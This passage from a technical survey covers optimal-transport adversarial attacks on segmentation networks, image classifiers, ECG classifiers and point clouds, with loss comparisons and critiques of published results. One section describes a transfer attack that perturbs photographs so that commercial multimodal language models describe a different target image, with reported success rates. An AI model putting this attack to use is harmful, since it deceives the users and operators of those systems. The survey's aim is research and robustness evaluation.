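Running the network takes far more memory than storing the transport plan. *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attack for Semantic Segmentation* (Rony, Pesquet and Ben Ayed, 2022) reports that computing the gradient for one large network on an image of this size takes about 22 gibibytes. A graphics card with enough memory for an L-infinity attack on the network can therefore probably hold the transport plan too. The plan takes only 67 megabytes for the 473 by 473 crops that Croce and colleagues use from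 PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs with 20 object classes and a background class.

Running time looks manageable as well. Rony and colleagues took about 24 hours to run 500 steps on each of the 500 Cityscapes validation images with their largest network, or about a third of a second per step. The exact projection halves its search interval 15 times and reads the plan several times per halving. On a card that reads 1.5 terabytes per second, ten readings per halving would add about 0.06 seconds to each step. This estimate ignores the arithmetic and the final correction for overfull pixels.

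Wu and colleagues set Frank-Wolfe's regularisation weight, 0.001, relative to the largest gradient entry. In an image with six million values, a few extreme entries could be thousands of times larger than the rest. If even the best half per cent of moves gain less than about 0.001 times the largest entry, the regularisation outweighs the network's influence for most pixels. The transport plan then becomes a blur, and the perturbation traces edges. An experimenter should therefore set the weight relative to typical gradient differences instead.

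### Pixels that are already wrong

The obvious per-pixel loss is cross-entropy, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the network's probability for the correct class. It works well against an image classifier, because the attack can stop once the answer is wrong. In segmentation, it wastes effort on pixels the attack has already flipped. With two classes, the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the network's raw scores is proportional to $1-p$, so a confidently wrong pixel with $p=0.01$ has almost ten times as much influence on the next step as a still-correct pixel with $p=0.9$.

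Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SegPGD*, weight correct pixels by $1-\lambda$ and wrong ones by $\lambda$, with

$$\lambda(t)=\frac{t-1}{2T}$$

at step $t$ of $T$. The first step ignores wrong pixels. Halfway through, they have a third of the weight of correct pixels, and by the end the weights are nearly equal. Gu and colleagues don't keep $\lambda$ at zero because pixels that the attack ignores can become correct again.

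Croce and colleagues use losses that reduce the influence of wrong pixels without such a schedule. One is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the network's probabilities and the correct answer, which multiplies the cross-entropy gradient by $\tfrac12\,p\log\frac{1+p}{p}$. In the two-class example, the wrong pixel's influence falls from ten times that of the correct pixel to about 0.7 times. Masked cross-entropy drops wrong pixels. A balanced version also divides each pixel's loss by the number of training pixels in its class, so that rare classes count as much as common ones. This targets mIoU, since mIoU can't exceed the average accuracy over classes.

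*TsallisPGD* (Matyasko, Lou and colleagues, 2026) contains the newest comparison. Its loss multiplies the cross-entropy gradient by $p^{1-q}$, and $q$ rises from −2 to 1 during the attack, ending at ordinary cross-entropy. The paper compares six losses, each run for 300 steps with the same optimiser. The table gives pixel accuracy (%) on PASCAL VOC for an adversarially trained network that scores 92.7% without an attack. CosPGD is an earlier attack that gives more weight to pixels where the network is still confident.

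| Loss | L-infinity 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cross-entropy | 89.0 | 77.2 | 53.1 |
| SegPGD | 88.7 | 73.0 | 35.9 |
| CosPGD | 88.8 | 73.1 | 34.6 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 88.7 | 74.0 | 38.4 |
| masked cross-entropy | 89.2 | 73.8 | 31.5 |
| TsallisPGD | 88.7 | 72.8 | 30.7 |

The choice of loss hardly matters at the smallest budget, because few pixels have flipped and the attack can waste little effort on them. It changes the result by more than 20 points at the largest budget. TsallisPGD had the best average rank for both accuracy and mIoU over 21 combinations of network, dataset and budget, but its lead over masked cross-entropy was often less than a point.

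The optimiser also affects the strength of the attack. Croce and colleagues tested SegPGD and CosPGD with plain PGD on what appears to be the same network, also for 300 steps, and accuracy at 12/255 was 45.3% and 56.6% respectively. Matyasko and colleagues' better optimiser reduced these figures by 9 and 22 points. It adjusts its step size automatically and shrinks the radius in stages, spending 30% of the steps at twice the actual radius, 30% at 1.5 times and the rest at the actual radius.

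A Wasserstein attack could easily use the same schedule. A transport plan at twice the radius can be made feasible by averaging it with the plan that moves nothing, which halves its transport cost. Exact projection would instead give the nearest feasible plan. For Frank-Wolfe, the Jensen-Shannon loss may work better than a masked loss, because a masked loss jumps whenever a pixel switches between correctly and incorrectly classified.

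### Minimising the movement instead

Rony and colleagues instead look for the smallest L-infinity change that makes the model misclassify at least 99% of the labelled pixels. Each pixel adds a condition, so a Cityscapes image has more than two million. The attack gives every condition its own penalty, which grows while the pixel is still classified correctly. It also ignores a growing share of the pixels whose predictions are hardest to change, reaching 1% by the last step.

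On one ordinary Cityscapes network, the new attack needed a median change of 0.24/255. DAG, an older attack that targets only the pixels the network still classifies correctly, needed about 6/255. The new attack needed less than 0.55/255 for every image, and the network's mIoU at 0.55/255 was 2.1%. An earlier study had reported an mIoU of about 50% for such networks at 1/255.

This method suits transport plans well. After each gradient step, it applies a proximal step, which balances staying close to the current point against reducing the size of the perturbation. If size is measured by transport cost, the proximal step is a single round of the exact projection with the transport penalty already chosen, so it doesn't have to search for the penalty. The method would estimate the smallest Wasserstein radius that ruins a segmentation, but the limit on pixel brightness would still have to be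 handled separately.

### Stronger tests and small objects

Defences for segmentation networks, like the 2019 Wasserstein defences, proved weaker when tested with stronger attacks. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024) ran ten attacks on each image at an L-infinity radius of 8/255 and kept the most damaging result. No single attack was strongest on all networks. Every network trained on half clean and half adversarial images fell to nearly zero accuracy and mIoU. These included networks they trained with SegPGD, a method for which Gu and colleagues had reported an mIoU of 13% on Cityscapes after 100 steps of PGD.

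They also found that failures on small objects have little effect on the usual mIoU, because it pools the pixels of each class over all test images and large objects dominate. One network from Croce and colleagues had a pooled mIoU of 32.8% under attack, but only 13.2% when the score was computed for each image and then averaged. Without an attack, the two scores were 72.1% and 74.1%. In their examples, the attacks completely removed small birds from the network's output, while part of a large bird remained. A Wasserstein attack should be tested with both scores, since it can use the whole image's budget on one small object.

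All these attacks use the gradients of the network they target. Park, Park and colleagues (2025), in *FSPGD*, studied attacks that transfer to a different network. Their loss makes the network's internal features differ from those of the clean image and makes the features of similar objects within the image less alike. On PASCAL VOC, perturbations made on one network reduced another's mIoU from 82.9% to 16.8%, while SegPGD reduced it to 59.0%. CosPGD remained stronger against the network on which the perturbations were made. A Wasserstein attack could use the feature loss without changing its budget.

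### When the true boundary moves

The hardest problem is deciding what counts as an error. Suppose the three bright pixels in the row (0.2, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.2, 0.2) are an object. A Wasserstein attacker can shift the object one pixel to the right, giving (0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.2). A network that labels the shifted image correctly disagrees with the original labels at pixels 2 and 5, so its IoU for the object is 2/4, or 50%.

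L-infinity attacks rarely cause this problem, because moving that edge requires changing a pixel by 153 of the 255 brightness steps. A Wasserstein attack can cause it at small radii. A Cityscapes image of average brightness 0.5 holds about 3.1 million units of mass, so a radius of 0.005 allows about 15,700 units of movement. Shifting a pedestrian 20 pixels wide and 50 tall by two pixels, with the same contrast as in the row, takes 3,600 units. A network that segments the altered image perfectly would score an IoU of 18/22, or 82%, for the pedestrian, and 50% for a post six pixels wide shifted by the same distance.

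An attacker maximising the loss has a reason to shift object boundaries, because the loss still uses the old labels and rises even when the network segments the altered image correctly. Adversarial training on these images would then penalise correct predictions near boundaries. It is unclear how often this would happen. Exact attacks on classifiers changed scattered pixels and did not shift whole objects, and many single-pixel changes fool the network without moving any boundary a person would recognise.

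One remedy is to leave out a band around the labelled boundaries. With $D_a$ for the distance from pixel $a$ to the nearest one, the score for a band of width $b$ is

$$\mathrm{Acc}_b=\frac{\text{number of correct pixels with } D_a>b}{\text{number of pixels with } D_a>b}.$$

In the six-pixel row, leaving out one pixel on each side of both edges removes the two false errors. Rony and colleagues do something somewhat similar when they ignore the object boundaries that PASCAL VOC leaves unlabelled. A band of two pixels is a reasonable start with 5 by 5 windows, but it may not be enough, because mass can pass from pixel to pixel at a faint edge and move the boundary further.

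Excluding a band of pixels along object boundaries also removes thin objects. A band of two pixels on each side would delete a four-pixel-wide post entirely, and Halmosi and colleagues found that networks are weakest on small objects. A better report would give accuracy at several distances from the boundary, with and without the attack, because networks make mistakes near boundaries even when they aren't attacked. Errors ten pixels inside a large object can't come from an edge that moved by two pixels.

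The transport plan can also provide a second set of labels. If each unit of mass carries the label of the pixel it came from, a pixel's new label is the class that supplies most of its mass. Counting an error only when the network's prediction matches neither the old nor the new label would keep many correct answers from being marked wrong. It would also miss some real mistakes, since a bright speck moved from a car onto the road isn't a piece of car. People would have to relabel a sample of the altered images to test how well either rule works.

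### Whether boundary pixels are the easiest targets

In *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026) write that pixels near object boundaries, in complex textures and in small objects are easier to perturb. But their experiments select pixels by the network's confidence, not by distance to a boundary. Attacking only correctly classified pixels with a confidence of 1 had little effect. Their attack starts with correctly classified pixels whose confidence is below 0.8, then raises the threshold to 0.91 after one step and 0.98 after three. With perturbations of up to 8/255, it reduced mIoU on PASCAL VOC to below 3% by the tenth step.

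Like the previous attack, TsallisPGD begins mainly with correct pixels of middling confidence, although Matyasko and colleagues describe it as starting with confident pixels, which suggests the opposite approach. At $q=-2$, a pixel's influence in the two-class case is proportional to $p^3(1-p)$, which peaks at $p=0.75$ and is less than a tenth as large at $p=0.99$. Neither paper tests the other's attack.

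Maag and Fischer compare two losses more directly. One gives extra weight to pixels where the network is uncertain, measured by the entropy of its probabilities. The other ignores pixels that the network already misclassifies with a probability of at least 75%. Ignoring these pixels generally worked better, raising the share of wrong pixels under PGD by up to 62.5 percentage points, and combining the two losses added nothing. Skipping pixels that are already confidently wrong therefore seems to matter more than targeting uncertain ones, many of which probably lie along boundaries. None of these studies measured how large a budget is needed to change a pixel's predicted class at a given distance from a boundary, which would answer the question.

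Even if predictions for boundary pixels do change first, the perturbation need not lie on the boundary, because each pixel's prediction depends on a wide area of the input. Maag and Fischer changed only a random subset of pixels, as many as a small patch would cover, and still caused errors over large parts of the image. This is encouraging for a sparse Wasserstein attack, though they needed changes of 16 to 32 brightness steps to outperform an attack that alters a single patch.

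The choice of loss could also bias a test of whether perturbations follow objects. If a loss gives more weight to uncertain pixels, and those lie along boundaries, the gradient may be stronger there for any budget. An experimenter should first measure the overlap with all pixels weighted equally, and run an L-2 attack with the same loss for comparison.

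## Time series, image patches and features: transport budgets on other data

An attack on a segmentation network can keep the transport of pixel mass and change only the loss. Other adaptations redefine mass or distance, and some don't use transport as a budget.

| Data | Mass | Distance | Role of transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| images, without conservation of mass | pixel brightness | horizontal plus vertical pixel steps | penalty, with a limit on the cost of mass that moves |
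| image patches | an equal weight for each patch | difference between the patches' pixel values | penalty |
| heart recordings | signal value at each time step | time steps | budget, alongside an L-infinity limit |
| features inside image encoders | an equal weight for each cluster of features | cosine distance between features | objective |

### Letting mass appear and vanish

Subramanyam, in *Sinkhorn Adversarial Attack and Defense*, argues that conservation of mass is too strict for images, because scaling them all to the same total discards information. The proposed attack uses unbalanced transport, which replaces the conditions on row and column totals with penalties:

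$$\min_{z,\ \Pi\ge0}\ \sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}C_{ij}+\eta\sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}\log\Pi_{ij}+\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\Pi\mathbf 1\,\|\,x)+\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\Pi^{\top}\mathbf 1\,\|\,z)+\frac{\gamma}{2}\|z-w\|_2^2 .$$

Here $\Pi\mathbf 1$ and $\Pi^{\top}\mathbf 1$ are the row and column totals, and $w$ is the image after the gradient step. The penalty $\mathrm{KL}(a\,\|\,b)=\sum_i\big(a_i\log\frac{a_i}{b_i}-a_i+b_i\big)$ is zero when the totals match and grows as they diverge. Subramanyam sets $\tau$ to 0.01 and $\gamma$ to 0.5, and scales the finished plan to a total of 1 before checking that its cost is at most 0.2. This limit cannot be compared with the radii of the balanced attacks.

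With these settings, transport has little influence. Suppose a white pixel turns black and a black pixel at distance $C$ turns white. Ignoring the small entropy term, the cheapest plan moves only a share $e^{-C/(2\tau)}$ of the mass and lets the rest vanish and reappear. If neighbouring pixels are 1 apart, that share is practically zero. Even if distance is in widths of a 28-pixel image, only 17% moves. Mass that vanishes doesn't count towards the limit of 0.2, so the limit alone would again allow the dimming attack that Hu and colleagues found. What keeps the image close to the original is mainly the size of the gradient steps. (Anyone implementing the attack should also check the update for $z$. The printed version adds $\frac{\tau}{\gamma}e^{-\beta_j/\tau}$ to $w_j$, where $\beta_j$ is the dual variable for column $j$, but minimising the objective gives $\frac{\tau}{\gamma}(e^{-\beta_j/\tau}-1)$.)

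The attack nevertheless defeats networks trained against balanced attacks. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Network | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, attacked | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 98.9 | 1.7 | 94.8 | 0.0 |
| trained by Wong and colleagues | 97.3 | 0.0 | 81.7 | 0.7 |
| trained by Hu and colleagues | 92.8 | 4.7 | 84.4 | 0.0 |

These results don't show that unbalanced transport is a better threat model, because the attacker may have a larger budget. A second table in the paper can't measure the strength of the balanced attacks either. It appears to give an ordinary MNIST network's accuracy under each attack, 0.0% for Wong and colleagues' and 4.66% for Hu and colleagues', but those are exactly the scores of the two hardened networks under Subramanyam's attack.

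An MNIST network trained on the unbalanced attack kept 90.2% accuracy under an iterated L-infinity attack that changed each pixel by at most 0.3. The networks of Wong and colleagues and Hu and colleagues, which used balanced Wasserstein training, kept 0.0% and 0.7%. The new network probably did better because its training resembled L-infinity training. It used 20 steps of 0.02, enough to change a pixel by 0.4 if the projection undoes little of each step. Like Hu and colleagues' training, it didn't help with everyday changes. The new network's accuracy on digits shifted by 20% of their width was 42.8%, compared with 47.9% for an ordinary network.

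Subramanyam also observes that the largest changes are in the foreground in MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, and suggests this is because the foreground is brighter. Both datasets have black backgrounds, so the observation is weak evidence about photographs.

### Comparing patches without their positions

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Internal Wasserstein Distance for Adversarial Attack and Defense*, divide each image into $N$ patches and give every patch the same weight. Moving weight from one patch to another costs the sum of the absolute differences between their pixels. Since the weights are equal, the cheapest plan pairs the patches one to one:

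$$W_{\text{int}}(x,z)=\min_{\pi}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|u_i-v_{\pi(i)}\|_1 ,$$

where $u_i$ and $v_i$ are the patches of the two images and $\pi$ is a pairing. Where a patch lies in the picture plays no part.

The row (0.2, 0.8, 0.5, 0.5) can be divided into two patches of two pixels. Swapping the patches gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.2, 0.8), which is at an internal distance of zero from the original. The pixel transport distance is 0.6, because 0.3 units of mass must move across each of two gaps. The internal distance also allows total brightness to change. Raising every pixel by 0.1 gives an internal distance of 0.2, but this change is impossible under balanced pixel transport at any radius.

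An attacker can therefore rearrange a scene as long as its patches look much the same. In one example, a photograph of a volcano became pictures with one or more volcanoes of various sizes, shapes and positions. Wang and colleagues use patches at several scales, which should limit the rearranging because coarse patches cover more of the scene.

The attack trains a generator for each image, together with a second network that learns to distinguish the generated patches from the originals. The generator's loss combines the second network's estimate of the internal distance with a reward for misclassification. The distance usually ends near zero, but the attack doesn't enforce a budget to guarantee this.

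On ten ImageNet classes, the patch attack fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-101 on 91.6% of images, compared with 79.8% for an attack that deforms the image and 21.4% for Wu and colleagues' exact projection at a radius of 0.005. The attacks had different budgets, and the patch attack made the largest average changes in both L-2 and L-infinity distance. Wang and colleagues also improved its results by giving the second network an image that PGD had already attacked, so adversarial textures in that image may account for some of its success.

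They then trained networks against generated images of this kind. The table gives accuracy in percent for ResNet-101 on the ten classes.

| Training | No attack | L-infinity PGD, 8/255 | Exact Wasserstein attack, 0.005 | Patch attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 79.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | not reported |
| PGD adversarial training | 69.2 | 44.0 | 54.4 | 5.0 |
| patch-based training | 71.8 | 45.6 | 52.0 | 5.4 |

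Patch-based training barely helps against the patch attack. Wang and colleagues attribute this to using one generator for all images during training, whereas the attack fits a new one to each image. On another architecture, Inception-v3, patch-based training raised accuracy under the exact Wasserstein attack to 63.4%, though, compared with 53.2% for PGD training.

Hu and colleagues and Wu and colleagues left open whether L-infinity robustness carries over to Wasserstein changes. The middle row shows that it can, at least at this small radius and with only ten classes. PGD training, normally an L-infinity defence, preserved most of the network's accuracy under an exact Wasserstein attack that reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to zero.

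### Heart recordings and signed values

*Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* keeps transport as a budget. The data are electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity as one number per time step. As for a single row of pixels, the distance comes from running totals:

$$W(u,v)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}|D_i|,\qquad D_i=\sum_{j\le i}(v_j-u_j).$$

Electrocardiograms contain negative values, which the method puts straight into the formula. This is harmless when both signals have the same total, because the formula uses only the differences between them. Adding 10 to every value of both signals makes them entirely positive without changing the result, so the result equals the transport distance between the raised signals.

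The attack allows unequal totals, which are a bigger problem. In a recording of 96 steps, raising the last value by 0.1 gives a distance of 0.1. Raising the first value by the same amount gives 9.6, because the surplus remains in every later running total. The distance behaves as if extra mass could enter only from the end of the recording, so late changes use far less of the transport budget than early ones. Requiring equal totals, as the balanced image attacks do, would remove this bias.

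Each round of the attack has three steps:

1. Change the signal in the direction that raises the classifier's loss.
2. Clip the change at every time step to an L-infinity limit.
3. Reduce the Wasserstein distance by gradient descent until the signal is inside the ball or the allowed iterations run out. The slope at step $k$ is $\sum_{i\ge k}\mathrm{sign}(D_i)$.

The third step finds an allowed signal, but not necessarily the nearest one. Working directly with the running totals, where the ball is an ordinary L1 ball, would be faster. Wegel and colleagues did something similar with flows on images.

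| Dataset | Task | Test recordings | Highest success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECG200 | normal heartbeat or heart attack | 100 | 62% |
| ECG5000 | five levels of heart failure | 4,500 | 100% |
| ECGFiveDays | which of two dates a recording of one man comes from | 861 | 74% |

On ECG200 and ECGFiveDays, attack success rose at first as the limits increased, then often fell. The fall can only reflect a poor search at the larger limits.

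The paper also reports that the Wasserstein attack usually beat L-infinity PGD at the same perturbation scale. The L-infinity radius was set to the largest change in any Wasserstein example, so the L-infinity ball contained all of those examples, and a perfect search of it would have done at least as well. The result therefore shows a weakness in the L-infinity search, which the Wasserstein attack's extra constraint may have helped it avoid.

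The radii are also hard to interpret. The paper mentions a change of 0.2 at a Wasserstein distance of 0.01, but under the printed formula, changing one value by 0.2 gives a distance of at least 0.2. The experiments must have used another scale.

Wasserstein smoothing, the certified defence that adds noise to flows of mass, helped only a little. With a noise level of 0.1, it restored the correct class for some successful adversarial examples at small distances, but the gain levelled off beyond a distance of about 0.06. With an L-infinity limit of 0.2, the gain was very small at every distance.

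The reported certificates are also doubtful. They use a noise level of 0.01 and average the network's predictions over 100 noisy copies. Even if all 100 predictions agreed, they would certify a radius of only about 0.012 with 95% confidence, yet the paper reports certified accuracy at radii beyond 0.1. The guarantee also assumes that signals have equal totals, so it doesn't cover every signal the attack can produce.

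### Transport as the attacker's objective

A multimodal language model takes both images and text. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, alter a photograph so that such a model describes it as if it were a different, target photograph. They can't compute gradients for commercial models, so they optimise the change on five open image encoders and send the altered photograph to the commercial models.

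Each encoder turns every patch of an image into a feature, a list of numbers that represents the patch's content. The attack groups each image's features into ten equally weighted clusters and matches the clusters of the altered photograph to those of the target. The distance between two matched clusters is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their features. The attack then changes the pixels to reduce the average distance, while another term aligns features of the whole images.

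Balanced transport would force every cluster to find a match, even a patch of background with no counterpart in the target. Jia and colleagues instead use unbalanced transport and adjust the penalty for each cluster of the altered image. If $r_i$ is the similarity of cluster $i$ to its best match, the penalty weight is

$$\rho_i=0.2\,\frac{r_i}{\bar r},$$

where $\bar r$ is the average over the clusters. A cluster with half the average similarity therefore has half the usual penalty for leaving mass unmatched.

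A separate L-infinity budget of 16/255, not the transport cost, limits how much the photograph changes. Lowering the transport cost makes the features more like the target's, but the cost doesn't directly measure whether the pixels changed by one brightness step or sixteen.

On six commercial models, the attack succeeded on 75.0% of 1,000 image pairs, compared with 58.9% for the best earlier method. In August 2026, it averaged 66.7% on five newer models, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5. An attack counted as successful if GPT-4o gave the descriptions of the altered and target images a similarity score of at least 0.5.

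Jia and colleagues tested the role of transport on three commercial models, with 100 image pairs each. Mean success was 70.3% without matching clusters, 82.3% with balanced transport, 82.0% with equal unbalanced penalties and 86.0% with adjusted penalties. Relaxing conservation of mass did not help by itself, and adjusted penalties produced 11 more successes out of 300 than balanced transport. Most of the gain came from matching local features at all, but they did not test a simpler matching method, such as pairing each cluster with its nearest counterpart.

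*OT-Attack* (2023) had already used transport to align image and text features when attacking vision-language models. *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) used it for defense, in a training loss that keeps a network's features for original and attacked images close together.

### Point clouds and object detection

Transport budgets seem well suited to point clouds, which describe a shape as a list of points in space, but they add little when perturbations are small. *AdvPC* (2019) defines the earth mover's distance between two clouds as the total distance between matched points in the best one-to-one matching. If every point moves less than half the smallest gap between points, the best matching pairs each point with its own original position, and the earth mover's distance is just the sum of the movements. *Eidos* (Zhang, 2024) lists the usual measures as L-p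 norms, two distances based on nearest neighbours, and a comparison of local curvature.

*NoPain* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2025) attacks point-cloud classifiers using a transport map from random noise to the features of known shapes, but transport is neither its budget nor its objective. The map divides the noise into regions, one for each shape. Where neighbouring regions lead to very different features, the attack blends those features and decodes the result into a new cloud. One version, which uses no classifier to build the attack, fooled four networks on 83% to 100% of shapes from ModelNet40, a collection of 3D models. Because the method mixes categories by design, the correct label of a blended shape may be unclear.

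For object detection, no published attack seems to use a transport budget.

### When a transport budget makes sense

To use a transport budget, the data should consist of non-negative amounts at known positions, like the brightness of pixels. Adding a constant can make a signed signal non-negative, but it also adds mass. A radius stated as a share of the total mass then depends on an arbitrary constant, so the budget has to be an absolute amount of mass times distance.

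The distance between positions should also reflect the real-world size of a change. Pixel and time steps can do this once the resolution is fixed. For example, ECG200 has 125 samples per second, so one step is 8 milliseconds. Distances between patch contents or network features measure similarity instead, so an object can move across the whole picture even when the total transport distance is small.

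The label must also stay correct under any movement within the budget. Shifting a digit by one pixel doesn't change which digit it is, but moving an edge even slightly can make a segmentation label wrong. Slightly delaying a whole electrocardiogram trace doesn't change the diagnosis, but delaying one wave relative to the next changes an interval that doctors measure. A budget for such data would have to limit changes to those intervals separately, because moving the smaller wave a long way uses little of the transport budget.
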